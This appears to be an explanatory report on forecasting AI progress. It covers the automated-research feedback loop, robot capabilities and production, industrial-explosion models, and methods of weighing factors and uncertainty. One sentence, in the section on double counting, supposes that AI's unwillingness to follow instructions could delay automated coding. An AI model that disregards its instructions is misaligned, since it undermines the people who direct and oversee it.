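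Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, their returns diminished sharply, with experiments growing as tokens to the power of 0.1. At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,000 times as many tokens. However, the number of experiments is a poor measure of research output, because chips limit how many a company can run, and agents that design better experiments raise output without adding to the count. OpenAI's compute also grew, so agents may have caused only part of the 1.6-fold increase.

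Training and longer thinking bring ever smaller gains for the same increase in compute, as Naam also points out. The economics paper's calculation already accounts for this, since every ECI point requires effective compute to grow by the same percentage, so subtracting a further penalty would count it twice.

The five- to tenfold shortfall looks like a reasonable estimate for the average loop since early 2025. Once compute matters, Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates imply loop strengths of 0.20 and 0.10, a fifth and a tenth of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The shortfall is much less reliable as a forecast, because the newest models may add more per point than the average, and replacing human researchers would raise the share of research spending that benefits from better AI. In Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation, full automation is enough to bring the loop close to the threshold.

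Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises further arguments on both sides. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved extremely quickly because computers could check its answers. Patel estimates that an automated researcher, working faster and around the clock, would do about 50 times as much each week as a person. With Greenblatt's exponent, 50 times the labour would make research 8.6 times as fast if compute stayed the same. If σ were 0.5, as in the earlier example, research would be only about twice as fast. Patel's figure is therefore a reason to expect a large initial jump, but it doesn't show that growth would keep accelerating.

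In his second essay, Naam questions whether more agents help much. Forethought assumes in its model that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, so a is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, so a is about 1.4. Naam finds that the clearest evidence on large teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the team adds the same amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. The value of a then falls towards zero, and the loop fades for any positive b.

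But those results may not hold for newer agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another. About 10,000 agents working together solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. This is strong evidence that large teams of agents can do original work, but weaker evidence about AI research, because testing a mathematical idea doesn't require training a model. More capable agents could also strengthen the loop even if adding copies of the same agent did little.

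The disagreement would be easier to settle if a company's compute stopped growing while its models continued to improve. The company's yearly gain in ECI points would keep growing without new chips if the loop were self-sustaining, but would shrink if Naam is right. A slowdown in compute growth around 2029 would roughly test this. Companies could run a smaller test sooner by giving some research teams successively better models but a fixed supply of chips.

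## Robotics and the physical limits on progress

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work depend on progress in robotics, because much of that work is physical. Robots could also speed up AI progress by building the chip plants, power supplies and laboratories that AI companies need. Physical work and construction both depend on how well robots handle unfamiliar objects and places, which they still do badly.

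### How robot models work

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Newer general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model from the company Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters. Four billion of them come from a model already trained on images and text, so the robot can recognise a fridge before it is trained to move. A smaller part, with 860 million parameters, produces a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some of them, takes new camera images and computes the next sequence.

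These models learn mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control, and the network is trained to predict the person's movements from the camera images. A model that copied good and bad attempts alike would learn a poor average, so Physical Intelligence labels recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. With these labels, the model can learn from failures, and the operator can request fast, top-quality work. A second model generates an image of how the scene should look a moment later, which guides the robot more precisely than an instruction such as "open the fridge door".

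Developers also use reinforcement learning and simulation, in which virtual robots can practise without wearing out real ones. Skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world better for moving around than for handling objects, because contact forces are hard to simulate.

### Why robots trail digital AI

Language models could learn from the internet, but developers have to record most robot movements themselves. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. This was one of ten tasks the company demonstrated from the Humanoid Olympics, a list of household challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson. Its robots succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

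Robots' athletic feats are a poor guide to how well they can do useful work. In 2026 a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human, while the best robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Unlike the ground a robot runs on, the objects it picks up can bend, slip or spill. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass.

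Long tasks are harder still, because errors compound and the models' memory is short. A robot's sensors can produce a terabyte of data a day, far too much to keep in a context window, and Physical Intelligence's latest model has a memory of at most 15 minutes. Hardware adds problems that better AI may do little to solve. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoid robots, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down.

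### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 robotics tasks in February 2026. Only two had reached full commercial use, picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting sites under water. Seven, including cooking, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture, were still at an early research stage or had serious limits even in the laboratory. Warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, partly because the owner can arrange the building around them. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

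In the company's own tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. Independent results are lower. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained seven robot models on the same simulated demonstrations and then changed one thing at a time. The best was π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, which averaged 52% success with one arm and 49% with two. They also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on the two-arm tasks without training it on the demonstrations.

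| Two-arm tasks | π0.5 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| Objects in new places | 70.5% | 41.8% |
| New objects of a familiar kind | 48.1% | 43.9% |
| New combinations of steps | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| New kinds of object | 18.6% | 52.4% |

Simulated tests can mislead, but the simulated ranking of models broadly matches the ranking in *RoboArena* (2025), for which a network of testers ran more than 600 paired trials on real robots. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, also found low success when conditions differed from training. π0.7 might do better than its predecessor on all of these tests, so they are stronger evidence of where robots fail than of how well the newest ones perform.

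The right-hand column bears on how fast robots could catch up. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that new language models currently do little for robots because robotics companies train small models on their own data. A capable enough general model might bypass that slow process, either by controlling robots directly or by greatly improving how developers train them. GPT-6.1-Sol's results partly support this. It handled new kinds of object far better than the specialised models, but it succeeded at only 26.5% of handovers from one arm to the other and 13.1% of tasks involving objects with moving parts. General models may therefore already have the understanding that robots lack, but not yet the fine control.

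Task length gives a rough idea of how far robotics has to go. Skild AI, a robotics company, said in 2026 that its S1 model could learn a new task of up to ten minutes from one video. At METR's seven-month doubling time, which roughly held for robotics too, robots would progress from ten-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks after 5.6 doublings, or a little over three years, and to month-long projects after nearly six years. The ten-minute figure is the company's own claim and came without a success rate, so these dates are probably too early unless progress speeds up.

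Self-driving cars show how long it can take to get from demonstration to daily use. In 2015 the head of Google's project said the team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. A decade later the project's successor, Waymo, carried passengers in 11 cities.

### Prices and numbers of robots

Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. The G1 costs about $13,500, 1X's Neo $20,000 and Figure's humanoid $130,000. Sales are growing fast from a very low base, but analysts' counts differ. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another firm's count of 19,100, up from 5,100. Part of the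 difference may come from robots with a human-like torso on wheels, which some manufacturers refuse to call humanoid.

Most of these robots do little that would speed up AI. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that 33.6% of them were used for entertainment, 27% for research or data collection, 12.8% for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics. WAM's source puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, but that category may include paid performers and guides. Conventional industrial robots are far more numerous, but their number is growing slowly. IFR (2026), the industry's international federation, counted five million in use in 2025, up 9%. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years.

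### The physical feedback loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving software, designing better chips and producing more chips. Producing more chips takes longest, because it requires building new plants. An ordinary factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Chip plants take longer. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Some power stations take longer still. The Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023, ten years after construction started.

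Manufacturing capacity also limits progress in robotics. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, a pace they consider unreliable because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. If robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand, they think a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

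Ten million robots running around the clock would work as many hours as 44 million people. If they were still four to ten times slower than people, they would do the work of only 4 to 11 million people. Better AI would therefore add as much to the robot workforce as several more years of building factories.

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that build robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) instead assumes that AI can already do all the physical work in industry. The US government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces the workers in these tables with robots and computing, assumes that all output is reinvested, and calculates that the whole set of industries could double about every year, even with no new technology.

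The estimated doubling time is not very sensitive to the price of robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first of the longer analyses behind Binder's article, assumes that a humanoid costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If factories run at today's hours, making robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* assumes that companies can redesign production around machines, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

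The first doubling takes much longer, because today's economy makes few of the machines that such growth needs. A simple version of the calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* is

years to double total output = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × k/s)

Here g is the growth rate of the automated sector, k is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and s is the share of today's output that investors put into the new sector each year. If g is 0.6 and k is 3, investing 13% of today's output each year doubles total output in 4.5 years. Investing 0.1%, which is 130 times less, delays the doubling only to 12.5 years, because the sector's growth soon makes up for a small start.

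A more detailed model tracks 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, but electricity takes four to five years under the most plausible assumptions about saving and construction time. The second doubling takes about half as long. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* confirms that energy is the tightest limit with current technology.

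### Objections to a fast physical loop

Binder's calculation doesn't estimate when robots will be able to do all this work, and the test results above suggest that they are far from it. Binder replies that an AI able to do every remote job would also have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to run machines. That seems plausible for planning and recognising objects, but less convincing for reliable handling, where GPT-6.1-Sol performed worst.

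A commenter on the first part of the series argues that advanced chip production could be the main limit, because the industry is so complex and its lead times are so long that extra money might not speed it up much. Binder answers that chips are a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, but concedes that a broad category in the tables could hide a bottleneck. His reply is more convincing for the economy as a whole than for AI, since steel and machinery production could grow quickly for years while AI companies still waited for chips.

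Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move into the remaining jobs. This assumes they could learn those jobs quickly. The transition model also assumes a planner who always invests in the right industries, while real investors would hesitate and regulators could delay construction. A one-year doubling time is therefore best treated as what industry could achieve once robots are good enough and most of the new plants exist, and the first doubling would probably take longer than four or five years.

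### How forecasts handle physical work

Most models of automated AI research leave this loop out. The AI Futures Project's model lets the supply of compute grow, but doesn't include AI that automates hardware research, chip production or the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, uses his judgement to adjust the model's results for this omission. With his settings, the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) arrives within three years of an Automated Coder, an AI that can take over all of a company's coding. Lifland raises this to 60%, but raises the chance that it arrives within one year only from 26% to 30%.

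Lifland's two main reasons are that hardware work could be automated and that researchers could switch to ideas that need less compute. Physical automation takes longer to have an effect, so it mostly adds to the chance of a slower takeoff, in which software improvements don't keep accelerating on their own but extra chips still lead to superintelligence within three years.

Leaving the loop out of a two-year forecast of digital ability makes little difference. The chips companies will use by then will come almost entirely from plants that already exist or are under construction. Even if robots learned tomorrow how to build a chip plant, they couldn't finish one in time.

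Over ten years the difference could be large. Suppose automated factories start adding to the supply of chips in five years, and then double it every year relative to the old trend. Ten years from now, AI companies would have 32 times as many chips as they would have had otherwise. If training compute rose in proportion, this would add about 23 ECI points, at the rate used earlier of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. That is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If each extra doubling took two years, the gain would be about 11 points.

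Including physical work in the target changes a forecast even over short periods. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of being able to do every remote job by 2032 and, if that happens, gives robots a 40% chance of matching people at physical work by the same date. The chance that machines can do all human work by then is 20%. Someone who accepts Binder's argument that the first ability brings the second might use 90% instead of 40%, which gives 45%. Two forecasters who agree about digital AI can therefore differ by more than a factor of two on the chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2032.

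## How forecasters choose and weigh the factors

Forecasters have four main ways of deciding which of these factors to include and how much weight to give each one.

| Method | How the factors enter | Where their weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Bundled into one curve | The period the forecaster fits |
| Structural model | Projected separately, then combined with equations | Data where they exist, otherwise judgement |
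| Expert elicitation | Chosen by each respondent | Judgement, usually unstated |
| Scenarios | Combined into a few possible futures | Usually none |

### Trend extrapolation

The simplest method is to extend the past trend in a measure of capability, such as the ECI or METR's time horizon. The trend includes the effects of everything that raised the score, so the forecaster needn't know the causes. But it will continue only if the factors together keep contributing as much as before. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year because training compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If growth in training compute fell to twofold, efficiency would have to grow sixfold to keep the trend going. Anyone who extends today's trend well past 2029 is therefore assuming that something will make up for slower growth in compute.

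Forecasters can also extrapolate indirect signs of capability, such as revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the current output of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The project gives this calculation some weight but concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off. It is also unclear how much revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

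There is no firm rule for how far to extend a trend. The AI Futures Project suggests guessing that a trend will last about as long as it already has. On that basis, METR's trend since 2019 could continue for about seven more years, but the faster pace since 2024 for less than three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, points out that extrapolation can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Forecasters who extrapolate typically mistake a temporary boost for a lasting change, or the reverse.

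### Structural models before the AI Futures Model

A structural model projects each factor separately, so it can show what happens if one of them slows. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, written in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Cotra converted expected gains in algorithms into extra compute and projected when developers would have enough. In general,

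years to milestone = log₁₀(effective compute needed / effective compute today) / yearly growth in powers of ten

The median date was about 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by several powers of ten. This uncertainty shifts forecasts less when effective compute grows faster. If the milestone requires 1,000 times more compute than expected, it comes 6.3 years later when effective compute grows threefold a year, but 2.8 years later when it grows 12-fold.

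Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In the model, software and hardware research consist of many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute rises. Research output depends on the share of tasks AI can do, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments. Research raises algorithmic efficiency, which raises effective compute and so lets AI do more tasks.

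One of the model's main assumptions is how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, closing it takes 3.7 years. If automation raises average growth over the period to 50-fold a year, it takes 2.4 years. With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for AGI. Epoch AI's GATE model uses a similar method and adds a model of how automation affects the economy. Its median settings give 2034.

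Structural models are less precise than they look because people can put very different numbers into the same equations. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* bases the compute requirement on scaling laws instead of the brain. One of its parameters depends on how quickly trained people can tell a model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI had no reliable data on this, so it used an internal poll to set a median of 53, with a 70% interval from 10 to 290.

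Forecasters can disagree widely even about inputs that sound measurable. *XPT Forecasts on Some Direct Approach Model Inputs* compares Epoch AI's figures with those from a forecasting tournament. Epoch AI assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected 6.4% to 11%. Over ten years, spending would grow 19- to 660-fold at Epoch AI's rates and 1.9- to 2.8-fold at the superforecasters' rates.

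These models' results typically look more precise than they are, because a few guesses can largely determine them. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's or Davidson's model.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, also tracks effective compute and feedback from automated research. But it estimates how much effective compute an AI needs from a benchmark, METR's time horizon, rather than from the brain. It divides the future into three stages, with five milestones along the way. AI first takes over coding, then acquires research taste, and finally does all AI research without people.

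| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Using 5% of a company's compute, match the output of all its human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Match the best human researcher's taste and fully automate AI research |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Surpass the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
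| Superintelligence | Surpass the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In the first stage, the forecaster starts with METR's data on how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time, and guesses how long that time horizon must be for an Automated Coder. The model then calculates the effective compute needed to reach it. Suppose the horizon has to double nine more times, and each tenfold increase in effective compute brings three doublings. The Automated Coder needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. That takes 2.8 years if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and 3.9 years if slower growth in chips reduces this to sixfold, a delay that extrapolating time horizons by date would miss.

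The AI Futures Project chose the time horizon because it considers METR's tasks the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. By default, each doubling of the horizon in the model takes less effective compute than the last. The project reasons that an AI able to outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Users can choose steady doubling instead.

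The length of the second stage depends mainly on how good AI's research taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, how quickly that taste improves, and how much research gains from faster coding when compute for experiments is scarce. In the third stage, simulations range from reaching superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until companies add more chips. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last in the median case with Lifland's settings. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last.

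The project says that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons so far | METR's measurements |
| Growth in compute and staff | Past growth, plus judgement about how much it will slow |
| Speed at which research taste improves | How quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures |
| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | Judgement |
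| Whether successive doublings get easier | Theoretical argument and judgement |
| General ability implied by research ability | A very rough conversion |

The horizon needed for an Automated Coder is especially uncertain. Kokotajlo asks whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. The difference is about ten doublings, which would take three years at METR's latest pace and six at its older one.

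#### Coding speed-up and revenue as alternative anchors

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates revenue as a function of capability. The other, which now gets the most weight, extrapolates uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes coding. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

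time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20, which would be reached in 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months, so uncertainty about the requirement matters much less than it does in forecasts based on time horizons.

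Today's uplift matters more. The wait would be 13 months with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but 33 months with a 1.2-fold gain, the top of the range from a METR study, which METR thought underestimated the gain. Uplift is therefore a better anchor in principle, but companies would need to measure it properly instead of relying on staff surveys.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which the project calls somewhat encouraging. The agreement seems to be only modest evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they concede they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The three forecasts also share assumptions about future compute and automated research.

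#### What the model leaves out

The model has no separate term for data. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so it can't represent a shortage of expert recordings or training environments. It also leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production described in the previous section.

Until the 2026 update, the model left out the time needed to retrain an AI with each new method, which made very fast takeoffs look more likely. According to the update, the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not predictions of what will happen if governments intervene.

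### Adjusting a model by judgement

Forecasters rarely adopt a model's output unchanged. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032. Lifland chose the later date mainly to account for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data, and also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

Lifland based his adjustment for mistakes partly on experience with an earlier model. That model had given December 2028 for a similar but more demanding milestone, while his own median was 2030, which he later thought looked more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the project had tested the new model more thoroughly.

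Kokotajlo instead kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions. Both forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Such adjustments make sense when a forecaster knows that a model omits something, but their size is harder to justify. Nothing in Lifland's reasoning shows that the right delay is 18 months rather than 6 or 40, and one earlier model that overestimated the pace of progress is weak evidence that the next one will. Publishing both dates at least lets readers see how much of the forecast comes from the model.

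### Expert elicitation and conditional questions

Another method is to ask experts for dates or probabilities. Each expert decides which factors matter, and a date alone doesn't show which ones they considered. Conditional questions, about how likely an outcome is if something else happens first, can show how much weight experts give to a factor.

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bengio and colleagues cite in the *International AI Safety Report*. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year over those six years, it would have to grow 1,728-fold a year to match that growth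 in two.

| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

To interpret these numbers, let A be the acceleration and C the condition:

P(A) = P(A if C) × P(C) + P(A if not C) × P(not C)

For the superforecasters, 8% must be at least 18% × P(C), so P(C) is at most 44%. They seem to have doubted that AI would master month-long projects in time, but thought that doing so would make a large difference.

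The experts' figures are harder to interpret. Their estimate could have stayed the same because they already expected AI to master month-long projects, or because they thought this would have little effect. Asking them directly for P(C), the probability that AI masters such projects, would distinguish the two. They considered the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They evidently gave great weight to full automation, but did not equate success on month-long projects with it.

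A third condition, beating people at the day-long research tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, was not very informative for either group. Many respondents already expected AI to do this by 2027.

This was a small pilot, and some respondents appear to have interpreted the acceleration differently. Group medians also may not fit the formula exactly, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. The survey is therefore more useful for showing what people disagree about than for estimating the chance of acceleration.

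#### Newer panel results

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

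The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, combining the experts' medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 and an overall median around 2057.

The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030. Superforecasters said 2028. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or many of them answered the two questions without comparing their answers.

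Questions about single inputs can also show where forecasters agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86, a difference that was not statistically significant. These groups' disagreements about AI progress are therefore probably more about what the computing power will achieve than how much of it there will be.

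When forecasters ask people for their predictions, the typical error is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second milestone might come later, but a 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording. Prediction markets, which let people bet on outcomes, have a related problem because they need a precise rule for deciding who won. Sarma and colleagues argue that this rule narrows what is being forecast and probably makes market dates earlier than survey dates.

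### Scenarios

A scenario describes one way the factors could combine and what AI would then be able to do. For its February 2026 paper, the OECD mapped the drivers of progress, interviewed experts and developed four scenarios for 2030. It considers all four plausible and assigns them no probabilities. Bengio and colleagues summarise the scenarios.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens to the factors | Historical comparison |
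|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much help | Larger training runs bring little, investment falls, or no breakthrough comes | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that remembers and corrects some errors | Scaling still helps, but hardware, energy and data limit it | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Inputs keep growing and new methods ease current limits | Moore's law |
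| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI's own research reinforce one another | DNA sequencing |

The main advantage of scenarios is that they can include qualitative changes that have no reliable trend. The OECD describes variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as AI that is forgetful or can do only digital work. These variants are useful because memory, robotics and reasoning may not advance together.

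Scenarios can also go out of date quickly. In the stalled scenario, progress levels off after 2025. The advances of 2026 have ruled that out, although progress could still stall at a higher level. At METR's latest pace, the time horizon on software tasks could reach a month in 2027. That would match part of the third scenario three years early, but only for software tasks.

Five factors that could each slow, continue or accelerate produce 243 possible combinations, so forecasters have to leave most of them out. One way to choose is morphological analysis, which lists the possible states of each factor and removes combinations whose states contradict one another. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, drew on this method and on Delphi, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing each other's. It describes its approach as pragmatic and not universally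 replicable.

A common mistake is to treat a few scenarios as the full range of possibilities, or to assume they are equally likely. A detailed scenario can also seem more convincing because it is vivid, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly.

Asking experts for probabilities can help only if the question is clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported a 28% chance of a "slow progress" scenario by 2030. A commenter objected that the experts had judged which of three scenarios would most closely match reality, not whether the slow one would happen as described. The institute agreed to correct this.

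The question also asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Someone certain that 30% would choose slow progress would appear to give it a 30% chance, despite being sure that most of the panel would choose another scenario.

### How forecasts count the same effect twice

Any of these methods can lead to double counting. The AI Futures Project found a case in its own code. To calculate how much growth in effective compute had produced past gains in time horizon, the model used an estimate of progress that excluded AI's help with research. But AI had already started to speed up research, so the true growth was higher. The model then included AI's help when it projected future growth.

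Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 powers of ten a year, including 0.2 from AI's help. Each power of ten then brings 2.5 doublings. A forecaster who leaves AI's help out of past growth counts only 1.0 power of ten a year and concludes that each one brings three doublings. If the forecaster then includes AI's help in the projection, the result is 3.6 doublings a year instead of three. Twelve doublings would seem to take 3.3 years instead of four, even though nothing had accelerated.

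Forecasters can easily make the same mistake without a computer model. A recent trend already includes the help that AI gives researchers today, so a forecaster who extends it should add only further increases in that help. Forecasters can also count delays twice. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, considers whether AI's poor judgement or unwillingness to follow instructions could hold up the Automated Coder. These problems reduce today's uplift, so, as Halstead notes, the trend should already include them. Adding a further delay makes sense only if they become a bigger obstacle as other abilities improve.

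Forecasters can make a similar error when different methods agree. Surveys, markets and models are only partly independent, since experts and market participants can read the published models and see the same benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues treat them as independent, and so take their shared shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. If several forecasts depend on METR's trend and that trend breaks, they will all be wrong.

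## How uncertainty grows over a multi-year forecast

A modest error in a yearly growth rate becomes a large error in a long forecast, because growth compounds. Suppose training compute grows by a factor of 2.5 to 5 each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 2 to 6, ranges that cover many of the estimates described earlier. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 5 to 30 each year. After five years, it has grown 3,125-fold at the low rate and 24 million-fold at the high one, so a sixfold difference in yearly growth has become a 7,776-fold difference (6^5) in the forecast.

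That calculation assumes that a forecaster who is wrong about this year's growth is wrong in the same way every year. If errors are independent from year to year, fast and slow years partly cancel out, and the range widens with the square root of time:

gap after t years if the error persists = 6^t

gap after t years if errors are independent = 6^(√t)

After five years, independent errors produce a gap of only about 55-fold. Real forecasts contain both independent and persistent errors. A late chip shipment lowers growth for one year and has little effect on the five-year total. Not knowing how fast algorithms improve causes a persistent error, which matters far more in a long forecast. A range based only on how past data scatter around a trend line will therefore make a distant forecast look too certain.

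### Why dates are less uncertain than levels

The time needed for a given gain depends on the logarithm of the growth rate:

years to reach a gain = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth)

A millionfold gain in effective compute takes 4.1 years if effective compute grows 30-fold a year and 8.6 years if it grows fivefold a year. The time needed therefore differs by a factor of about two, even though the same two growth rates lead to levels of effective compute that differ by a factor of 7,776 after five years.

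Differences in the assumed growth rate compound over a multi-year forecast. Genewein and colleagues round their combined growth rate of 11.25-fold a year down to tenfold and calculate that another decade of growth at that rate would raise effective compute ten-billion-fold. The rounding alone lowers the ten-year total by a factor of 3.2. They also cite measurements of training efficiency that range from threefold to sixfold a year. Using sixfold instead of threefold would make the ten-year total about 1,000 times higher, but the ten-billion-fold gain would arrive only about two years sooner, after 7.4 years instead of 9.5. They warn that decision-makers may learn little from the median of such a forecast.

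### Correlation and feedback

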